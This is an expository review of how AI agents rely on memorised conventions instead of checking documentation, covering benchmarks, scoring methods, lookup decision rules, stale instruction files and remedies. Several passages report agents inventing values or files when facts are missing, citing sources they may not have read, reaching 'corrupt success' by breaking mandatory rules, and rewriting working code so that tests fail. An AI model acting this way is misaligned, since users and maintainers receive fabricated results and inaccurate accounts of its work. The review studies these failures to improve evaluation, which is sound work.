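The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed. The second column of figures is the chance that an agent completes a task in all four separate attempts.

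| Setting | Best score, one attempt | Best score, all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the documents | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Agent receives the necessary documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| No documents (average of all models) | About 2% | – |

The closed-book figure is about as low as it could be. In two of the 97 tasks the information is missing on purpose, and the agent passes by not making it up, which accounts for 2%. But the figure is a poor measure of how well models can guess a bank's rules, because an agent that guessed the correct procedure would still fail if it didn't know the name of the tool.

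A low score on this test also doesn't mean that an agent guessed, because the best model failed 60% of the tasks even when it was given the necessary documents. To separate the causes, Shi and colleagues also measure the share of necessary documents that reached the agent at any point. With the same search engine, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%.

Some failures look like agents relied on a convention. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards and recommended several, although the documents described referral bonuses for other accounts. Shi and colleagues put about 23% of failures in a category that combines such assumptions with inefficient searching. That share is approximate because a language model sorted the failures.

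Scores have risen considerably since then. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from the company that made the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 scores 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% for succeeding on all four. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5% in its own runs. Although the test imitates private knowledge, its files are public, so later models may learn the tasks in training, and the closed-book test will need repeating.

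### Facts newer than the training data

Asking about recent facts also prevents a model from answering from memory, and the tester does not have to invent a world. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such questions in *EvoBrowseComp*. One agent searches the web for facts that became available from January 2026 onwards and combines them into a question. Another checks that the recent facts are credible and removes older facts that are too well known. A third maps the steps needed to reach the answer and looks for shortcuts. Together they produced 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Some of the clues are older facts, but the final answer must depend on a recent one.

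Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 46.2% on the English questions and 38.3% on the Chinese ones. Without tools it scored 9.0% and 14.0%. People who had two hours per question and no AI assistant solved 22%.

Some of a 2026 model's score without tools may come from memory. But DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, scored 6.3% and 10.3% without tools, the second-highest result in each language, and it can't have memorised events that had not happened. Either some answers were available earlier than the pipeline was designed to allow, or a model can work them out or guess them from the clues. DeepSeek-V3.2 also ran all three of the agents that made the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Including a model too old to know the facts can help a tester estimate how much of a closed-book score is guesswork.

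*EvoBrowseComp* also uses a filter that would be harmful in a test of documentation lookup. Six models attempted each question three times, and if more than 80% of the 18 attempts agreed on the same wrong answer, the researchers assumed that the question had more than one right answer and discarded it. That assumption is reasonable for questions about the web, but with a codebook, a strong convention leads models to agree on one wrong answer. The filter would therefore remove the very questions on which models share a stable error.

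The limit of 40 tool calls per agent also affects the score. An agent that searches thoroughly but runs out of calls gets the same mark as one that guesses wrongly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% in English at its high reasoning setting but 16.5% at its maximum setting, where it went over the limit on 75.5% of the questions.

Recent facts stop working as a control once newer models have learned them. *EvoBrowseComp* plans to run the best available models without tools once a year and drop any question that most of them answer. Even while the facts are new, the test covers only cases in which the model can't answer from memory. It can't show whether an agent would check a column name whose meaning it already assumes.

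### Choosing a model that remembers less

When several models work together, the tester can limit the memory of one of them. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, studied systems in which a main agent splits a question into parts, subagents search for each part, and a separate model writes the final answer from their reports. To find out whether the main agent or the subagents need the larger model, they used the same answering model throughout.

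If the answering model already knew the answers, good and bad searches would lead to similar scores. Cai, Zhao and Li therefore tested two candidates on their 3,869 questions without any search results. DeepSeek gave exactly the expected answer to 36.65% of them and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%. They chose Qwen, the less knowledgeable model, to measure search quality more clearly.

The measurement still doesn't exclude memory. Qwen answered 18.58% of the questions correctly without evidence, and the best complete system reached only 42.5%. Cai, Zhao and Li therefore go too far when they take the low score as confirmation that Qwen's correct answers depend on the evidence.

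They had also removed 256 of the original 4,125 questions because the main agent answered them without searching. This filter misses questions that the agent could have answered from memory but searched for anyway. DeepSeek's closed-book score was measured on the remaining questions, so the model could still answer about 1,400 of them from memory.

Recalled knowledge can also re-enter through the main agent. Replacing a small main agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score by about 11 points, which Cai, Zhao and Li attribute to better splitting of the questions. They instructed the main agent not to put guesses into its queries. But in *Hi-Q*, GPT-5 supplied linking facts that had not been retrieved, so a knowledgeable main agent might do the same here, which could account for some of the gain. A closed-book test of the main agent, role by role, would help settle this.

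### What the agent opened first

Of the six controls, only logs record when a lookup happened. An agent commits to a meaning when it first acts on it, for example by writing a query that uses WTMEC2YR as body weight or by telling the user what the column holds. If it opens the codebook only after that, it may be checking its guess or looking for something to cite. The tester needs to define what counts as a commitment before seeing the results, so that the results don't influence the definition.

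The log should record what the model was shown, because a document it never saw can't have influenced it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of which documents help a search agent, takes its list from the documents the agent was shown. Recomputing the top ten search results would give a different list, because the system never shows the agent the same document twice.

A lookup in the log does not prove that the agent used the document, because the agent may have ignored it or the tool may have cut off a long file before the relevant entry. A missing lookup is good evidence that the agent did not read the definition, though a tool can load an instruction file without recording it. It is weaker evidence that the agent relied on memory, because the agent may have worked out the meaning from the data, as when adult weights of around 180 suggest pounds.

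A model may decide what a term means in reasoning that its developer does not publish, then open the codebook and appear to have looked first. If the tester alters the codebook and the agent gives the altered answer after opening it, the tester knows that the lookup affected the answer, whatever the agent had assumed before.

An agent's own account of what it consulted is weak evidence, although asking for it is much easier than reading logs. The model writes the account the same way it writes the answer, by producing likely text, and "According to the codebook" is likely after any question about a codebook. The evidence for this weakness is indirect. In Koniukhova's test, coding agents told users that outdated code was current, and in Khan and Bhuyan's, adding a few words moved a citation to the wrong passage. Neither study asked agents to list the files they had opened, and an agent whose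 trace is still in its context may do that quite accurately. A tester can check the list against the log, but the log already shows which files the agent opened.

### Marking the answers

Ordinary marking encourages guessing. If a wrong answer and "the documentation does not say" both earn nothing, an agent loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and declining earns 0. An agent that has a chance $p$ of being right gains from answering only if

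$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 3 points, when it is more than 75% sure. This works only if the agent can tell that it is guessing. DeepSeek's confidence did not indicate whether it was right about common words with a new meaning, so a penalty alone would probably not have prevented those errors.

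A test can also include questions that the documentation doesn't answer. Tighidet and colleagues wrote such questions for every document, and the two bank tasks with missing information serve the same purpose. The agent should get full credit for saying that the answer is missing, but a tester should mix these questions with answerable ones and check the log, because an agent could otherwise earn the credit by declining without looking.

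Separate marks for the answer and the process keep a lucky guess from passing as a lookup. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on patient records, lists steps that an agent must take and shortcuts that it must not. One forbidden shortcut is to treat the time when a doctor ordered a procedure as the time when someone performed it. The two are often close, so the shortcut will often give the right verdict. The process score is

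$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_m w_m z_m}{\sum_{m:\,w_m>0} w_m}\right)$$

where $z_m$ records whether item $m$ on the list occurred and $w_m$ is its weight, which is negative for a shortcut. With two required steps worth 2 points each and a shortcut worth −3, an agent that does all three scores (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25.

*CliniCARE-Bench* also reports "defect-free accuracy", which counts a right verdict only if the agent took no forbidden shortcut. In the invented example, the defect would be leaving the codebook unopened. If the agent gave 50 of its 184 right answers without opening it, defect-free accuracy would be 134 in 200, or 67%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 92%.

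This measure is stricter than averaging the two marks, which lets a good answer make up for a bad process. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) objects to such averages and uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct final state that an agent reaches by breaking mandatory rules.

Process marks are only as informative as the rules behind them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, had earned a perfect score, and found at least one broken rule in 48 of them. However, one very common violation was just writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a "lucky pass" in which an agent earned full marks for the task and 0.38 for the process. The agent had spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before finding the answer by chance, which is inefficient but is not recall. To measure lookup,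 the process mark should be based on a narrow criterion, such as whether the agent opened the entry for a column before using the column.

An evaluation can't tell recall from retrieval just by counting searches. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Sierra saw the number of searches per bank task fall from 19.4 to 9.1 while the success rate rose by 12 points. The newer model wrote more precise queries, and it searched again when the customer brought up something new.

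A single run can mislead too, because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Cai, Zhao and Li averaged four runs per question. An average gives a steadier score but hides how reliable the agent is on each task, which is why Shi and colleagues also report how often it succeeds four times out of four. With one search method, GPT-5.2 completed 24.7% of the bank tasks on one attempt. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of four successes in a row would have been

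$$0.247^4 \approx 0.4\%,$$

but the measured figure was 13.4%. So the agent was dependable on some tasks and nearly hopeless on others.

The same count is useful for lookups. An agent that opens the codebook in half of its runs on every question has a lookup rate of 50%, and so does one that always opens it for half of the questions and never for the rest. Only the second agent's lookups depend on the question. If the names it never checks are the familiar ones, such as WT, more runs will only repeat the same guesses, so the tester should alter those entries first.

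## When should a model look things up, and what makes it do so?

An agent that looked up every name in the codebook would never have to guess, but it would spend much of its time confirming obvious meanings, such as that a column called AGE holds ages. Lookups take time and computing, and documentation can be wrong, so the best policy is to look up some names but not all.

### A rule for deciding

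Let $p$ be the chance that a local definition differs from the convention the model remembers, $c$ the cost of acting on the wrong meaning, and $k$ the cost of looking. A lookup is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot c > k, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{k}{c}.$$

Two guesses about an invented database show how the rule works. Each tool call takes ten seconds, and one call can read the schema or list a column's codes, so $k$ is one call.

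An agent needs to query a table, and its guess that the table is named `orders` has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the guess is wrong, the database rejects the query and the agent has to read the schema anyway, which adds two calls. Guessing therefore adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 calls on average, while reading the schema first always adds one, so the agent should guess.

The agent then filters the orders by the region code "SW", with only a 5% chance that the database uses a different code. But a wrong code gives a count of 0, which could easily be true, and the figure goes into a report. If somebody later spends an hour finding the mistake, that is as long as 360 calls take. Guessing therefore wastes the time of 0.05 × 360 = 18 calls on average, so the agent should check. Checking would save time on average even if the chance of a mistake were only 0.3%.

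The agent should check the guess that is more likely to be right, because no error message will appear if that guess is wrong. In Roig's database tests, however, agents often checked only after an error.

One lookup can also clarify what several column names mean. If an analysis uses ten columns and each has a 1% chance of an unusual meaning, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. An agent that considers each column separately may never open the codebook, even when the combined risk justifies doing so.

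The rule so far assumes that a lookup always gives the right answer. If reading corrects a mistake with probability $a$ and causes one with probability $b$, the condition becomes $(a - b)\,c > k$. In the contract test by Wu and Xiao, $a$ was about 10.9% and $b$ about 5.5%, so the new mistakes cancelled about half the benefit of the corrections.

### Why confidence can't supply the probability

For common words with a new meaning, a model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so it was not a reliable way to estimate $p$ for those words. A second model's uncertainty was no more useful. Wu and Xiao measured how uncertain a small open model was on the same questions. For redefined common words, its uncertainty predicted the errors of two larger models with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

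In adaptive retrieval, a program decides for each question whether to search and for what. SlimPLM (2024), for example, uses a small model to choose what to retrieve. Such methods can avoid unnecessary searches on questions that a model can plainly answer, but they will probably also fail to look up the definition of a familiar word, because the question doesn't look uncertain.

A more workable policy goes by kind of item, and a developer can set it in advance.

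| Item | Usual result of a wrong guess | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a table, column or function | Error message | Schema or API reference |
| Meaning of a column | Plausible result | Codebook |
| Codes within a column | Count of 0, or the wrong group | Codebook, or the values in the data |
| Unit | Result off by a constant factor | Codebook, then the range of values |
| Library version | Code that often still runs | The project's requirements file, then the documentation for that version |
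| Capitalised term in a contract | Sensible-sounding answer | Definitions clause |

Only the first row is usually safe to guess. An agent can follow this policy without knowing whether it is right about a particular name, though it will sometimes look up things it already knows. The developer can estimate $p$ for each row by comparing a sample of the agent's guesses with the documentation.

Such a sample is informative because models tend to fail in the same places. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to update a program from one version of Pydantic, a Python library, to the next. The models had no files or tools. When the researchers renamed everything in the library so that memory of Pydantic no longer helped, 66 of 70 attempts passed exactly the same 24 of 79 tests.

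### What memory saves

Familiar names save agents a lot of work. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) built a simulated computer system with 28 tools for jobs such as listing a folder or testing a network connection. In one condition, the tools had ordinary names like list_dir. In the other, a program replaced the names with random labels like fn_3d8a and relabelled the inputs and outputs. Agents in this second condition had no documentation and had to learn what each tool did by trying it.

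Across 15 models, agents completed an average of 93% of five-task sessions with ordinary names, but only 32% with scrambled ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every session in both conditions, but it needed about 81 actions with scrambled names, compared with 25 with ordinary ones. An agent that distrusted every familiar name would be in a similar position to one working with scrambled names.

In a harder version, seven of the labels change places between tasks. An agent that keeps track of its earlier results can recover cheaply. Suppose fn_a used to search files and now lists users. If fn_b used to list users, fn_b must now do something else, so it is a sensible label to try next. Repeating this step leads to the file search after at most six extra calls. Some tasks don't need any of the tools that moved, so for a task that uses four tools the expected cost is

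$$\left(1 - \frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right) \times 6 \approx 4.25$$

extra calls, where the fraction is the chance that none of the four moved.

The agents rarely used this method. Within three actions of seeing that a label had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the label its earlier results pointed to in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.8% expected from random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12% to 14% of cases, compared with 10.6% at random. Both mostly searched label by label. More reasoning helped Sonnet finish more tasks but did not make it follow the cue more often.

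Toh and colleagues report that agents took 5.6 to 8.9 times as many actions to recover as the efficient method takes. This overstates the waste caused by moved labels, because the agents also used more actions than necessary when no labels moved. Subtracting those extra actions leaves about 4.4 to 5.4 times. People might well miss the pattern too. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an agent by how much it searches, since these agents searched a lot and made little use of what they had already found.

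Searching can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. The problem was greater in models that reason at length and in deep research systems, and it grew over the course of a conversation. An agent looking for a column that the codebook omits might likewise settle on a similar entry. Models declined more readily when the search results included negative evidence, so it may help to state in the codebook when a field's meaning is unknown.

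Agent programs also vary widely in how many tokens they use to look things up. Among the set-ups that passed every test in the study by Mohammadi and colleagues, the highest token use was 12.8 times the lowest, because some set-ups reloaded the same content more often. On SWE-bench, which uses real and widely known code, what an agent read no longer predicted whether it succeeded, probably because the models already knew much of that code.

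### When the documentation is out of date

The decision rule also has to allow for outdated documentation. Coding agents usually load a project's instruction file at the start of every session and may trust it too much. Developers often neglect these files. In one survey of 441 company repositories, they had never changed 73.8% of such files after adding them.

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. Each file required one convention while all the existing code used another. A file might contain the line "Report warnings and status messages with print()" in a project that used Python's logging system everywhere. Adding a feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. For every kind of choice, the two conventions were swapped in some projects, so a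 model's general preference for logging could not explain the results.

Claude Code and Codex CLI worked on every project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file. Another 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them.

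Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's general instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4%.

The researchers think the model follows the file over the code because of how each reaches it. Agent software presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The effect of the sentence fits this explanation, because it backs the code with an instruction. Presenting the same file as tool output would have tested the explanation more directly, but Xu and Wu did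 not do this.

In all 40 of these projects, the file was the outdated source. The sentence could do harm in other projects, because it makes agents follow one source without helping them work out which is right. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its code, the sentence would make agents continue the old one.

An outdated convention can be worse than none. In the study by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, even when the standard led to worse code. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in that experiment chose the better implementation every time when the standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard favoured the worse option.

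### Old paths and commands

An outdated path is easier to detect than an outdated convention, because the agent finds nothing at that path. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated lines from the instruction files of active open-source projects: a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, a file's old location, and the steps for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs with the line left as it was, corrected, or removed. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

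| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The rows differ mainly because the tasks differ. Every fix in the first group ended with running the tests, while no task in the last group needed the file in question.

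The agents fixed the bug in almost every run, so checking only whether they fixed it would have missed the problem. The outdated command found no tests and stopped with an error, but the agents had passed its output through another program that shows only part of the text, and the computer reported that the whole command had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this line, its first check after fixing the bug tested nothing.

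Sonnet used about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The difference is suggestive but not significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. With the command removed, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests, so correcting the command is better than deleting it.

In the 20 runs that used an old path after its removal, the agents guessed from convention. No file mentioned the old folder any longer, but they inferred from the code's layout that it should exist.

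Agents usually found the right location within a few calls, but none of them corrected the instruction file, so the problem would recur in the next session. They mentioned the mismatch in the final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path. With Xu and Wu's sentence, which asks for such reports, in every run both agents listed the conflicts they found, which a maintainer can use to correct the file.

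### Is a flawed guide better than none?

In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents written guides to tasks such as finding a destination on a map and crafting a weapon in a dungeon game. They then introduced errors into the guide, or changed the world so that a correct guide no longer matched it, but kept every task solvable. The table gives success rates for GPT-4.1 mini and for a small group of people.

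| Guide | Map, model | Map, people | Game, model | Game, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85% | 96% | 70% | 61% |
| Wrong | 72% | 72% | 12% | 44% |
| No longer fits the world | 65% | 78% | 42% | 78% |
| None | 30% | 44% | 16% | 33% |

On the map, even a wrong guide was much better than none. In the game, a wrong recipe left the model slightly worse off than having no guide, though it still helped people. One reason may be that a walker who takes a wrong turn can still see the surroundings, whereas a player who follows a false recipe spends effort on a weapon that doesn't exist. The human figures are rough because the study included only five people.

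In one failure, a guide written in summer told the agent to turn at a cluster of red bushes. Following it in winter, the agent saw a dense cluster of snow-covered bushes in the right place, decided they didn't match, and walked on.

Fu and colleagues found that warning agents about flaws had mixed effects. They told agents what kind of flaw to expect and showed them an example of recovery. The warning raised success from 48% to 60% in a cooking task where ingredients had gone missing from storage. But it lowered success from 22% to 16% when directions gave the wrong number of steps. It also lowered success from 65% to 58% when agents had a perfect cooking guide, because they began to doubt correct instructions.

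If a share $s$ of the cooking guides had the storage problem and the rest were perfect, the warning would help overall only if

$$12s > 7(1 - s),$$

which means that more than about 37% of the guides would have to be flawed. For a codebook that is nearly always right, a general warning would probably do more harm than good. Xu and Wu's sentence may have worked better because it named another source that the agent could open and compare. These models are also well behind the current ones, which may handle warnings better.

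### Remedies for not reading

The simplest way to stop an agent from skipping a definition is to put the definition in the prompt. Mohammadi and colleagues invented four software libraries and asked models to update programs from version 1 to version 2 of each, with 12 requirements per library. In 154 attempts without files or tools, the models met none of the requirements. With the list of changes and the source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the 12 requirements, and 213 met all 12.

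Models used a fact as reliably when it was at the far end of 128,000 characters of prompt as when it was next to the code they were editing. A short data dictionary fits in that space, but a national survey's documentation can be many times longer, and then someone has to choose what to include. When the necessary facts were missing, agents usually made up a value or a file. How often they reported that they could not proceed varied by model, from never to every trial.

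Many projects instead give the agent a short file that points to the documentation. In *Coding agents skip API Platform unless AGENTS.md says what to build*, Bluchet (2026) tested how well this works. Bluchet maintains API Platform, a framework for building web services on top of the better-known Symfony. Agents kept writing Symfony controllers, code that handles each web request by hand, and switched off most of API Platform's features. They had learned how to switch them off by searching the framework's source code, not its documentation.

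Bluchet gave Claude Haiku a task that API Platform's built-in features handle, and ran it three times in each of four conditions. Without instructions, most agents wrote controllers instead. With the project's official AGENTS.md, which points to the documentation, they still wrote controllers in two of three runs. Agents did better with a larger package that included 15 "skills", which are instructions an agent can open when needed, but they never opened one. Bluchet concludes that any improvement came from the AGENTS.md file in the same package.

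Bluchet's own file did clearly better than the official one. It opens with the decision, "Build every endpoint with API Platform, not with Symfony controllers", then gives the reason and a recipe for each common job. The file loads automatically and contains what the agent needs, so the agent no longer has to decide to read anything. But Bluchet wrote the file knowing what the task required, and three runs per condition are too few to show how large the effect is.

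The scores in this test would not have revealed the problem, because agents that ignored the documentation scored higher on an earlier version of the framework. Agents that bypassed the framework passed all 281 automatic checks, while those that used it as intended passed 270 to 278. Most of the lost points came from bugs in API Platform, which its developers then fixed.

A prompt can also require the agent to open the documentation before it infers what a field means. This worked well for Granite in Roig's simplest database task, but a schema takes only one call to read, while a codebook may take many searches. Making the agent copy each column's entry into its notes before using the column might help, because a reviewer could check the notes, and a missing entry would show that the agent was about to guess. The instruction could cover only column meanings, codes and units, so that the agent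 doesn't waste calls on names that the database will check anyway.

### Glossaries and live vocabularies

A glossary shortens the search by collecting local definitions in one place, but it helps only if the definitions come from the source, because explanations a model writes from memory hardly improve its answers.

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a glossary for companies that make heating and cooling equipment. Each entry gives an abbreviation's full form, its definition, the models and revisions it applies to, the manual passage that supports it, a version number and a responsible person. The models and revisions matter because an abbreviation can mean different things on different machines. DISCH, for example, can refer to the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler and to a position after the heating coil on another, so a single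 definition would be wrong for one of them.

Under this proposal, the agent receives only the glossary entries for terms in the case at hand, and it must cite both the entry and the manual. The record of each decision includes the glossary version, so if someone later corrects an entry, the company can find the decisions that relied on it. Akhtar and Freeman do not measure whether any of this makes the agent's decisions more accurate.

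They also suggest that Jev, the model that reports its own confidence, classify each item first and send only the doubtful ones to a full debate between agents, to save effort. Jev's confidence was a weak predictor of its errors when it lacked the definition, so it should receive the glossary entry before it classifies anything. In their proposal, a person still reviews the confident cases, which limits the harm from mistakes Jev makes confidently.

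Writing a glossary after the fact is laborious and can introduce new errors. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that one climate archive needed 1,768 short descriptions rewritten in plain language before people could search it with ordinary questions. The writers had to infer some of the missing context. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend that data producers supply this context and that experts review any entries a language model drafts.

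Exact names can be checked by a program, like the one that compares the group's dataset identifiers with the archive's live vocabulary. *CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does the lookup earlier, fetching the currently valid options from a data service before it writes the download script. An option that the service has withdrawn should therefore never reach the script.

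This system completed all 85 tasks in its benchmark, and its reports scored 8.32 for quality, compared with 3.26 for GPT-5 working without it. Those figures also reflect the system's planning and repeated debugging, so they don't show how much the live lookup contributed. The system also writes eight versions of each download script and runs them in turn until one succeeds. This works well against invalid options, but a script that requests the wrong valid variable will also run. Checking the live vocabulary can't rule out that mistake either, because it confirms that a name exists but not that it means what the agent thinks.

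### Remedies for not following

Other agents have the necessary information and still don't use it. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an evaluation by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent had descriptions of the data, and its program located the variable for the area of each grid cell but didn't weight the cells by how much of each is land. The resulting figure looked fine and was within a few per cent of the right one.

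Zhou and colleagues restricted the same models to a catalogue of tested tools with the correct handling built in. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%, though the test had only seven tasks, all in hydrology. Telling this agent to read more would not have helped. The tools work because the agent no longer has to remember the local rule, but someone had to write them, and they can't help with an analysis that none of them covers.

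When agents write their own code, a program can inspect it before it runs. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend checks that reject faulty code, such as code that averages over a map without weighting by area or ignores the codes for missing values. The agent gets an explanation and can try again. Further checks test the results, for example for physical plausibility. These checks follow the policy of deciding by kind of item, since they apply regardless of the agent's confidence. Kuznetsov and colleagues do not report how many errors each check prevents.

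Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest similar safeguards for coding agents, but did not test them. The software that loads an instruction file could flag paths that no longer exist, and an agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. A path check would still miss an outdated convention, such as an instruction to use print in a project that has moved to logging, because print still works.

Xu and Wu's sentence belongs with these remedies because the agents in their test had read the code but followed the other source. The sentence would not help an agent that never opened the relevant file.

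### What training changes

Training might address both failures, but the available results don't separate them. *DataPraxis* (Jia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 5,000 records of successful data analysis. To create the tasks, agents explored real datasets in several rounds, basing each new question on earlier findings. Another agent checked the methods and the definitions of measures behind each finding before it could be used this way. The models then learned from complete solutions that started with only the raw files.

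The new training raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 26.5% to 49.7% on the hard part of DABStep, a test of multi-step data analysis. Training on the same number of examples from an earlier dataset, DataMind, raised it to only 38.4%, so the number of examples doesn't explain the whole gain. On the easy part, where the model already scored about 85%, the new training made almost no difference.

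Some of this improvement may come from reading data descriptions more carefully, but Jia and colleagues did not measure that. They also chose training examples by grading the finished work. An agent that guessed a column's meaning correctly could pass that filter as easily as one that looked it up, so the method may reinforce correct guesses as well as lookup. To train for lookup specifically, developers would have to reward opening a column's definition before using its name, or include tasks in which the usual meaning gives the wrong answer.
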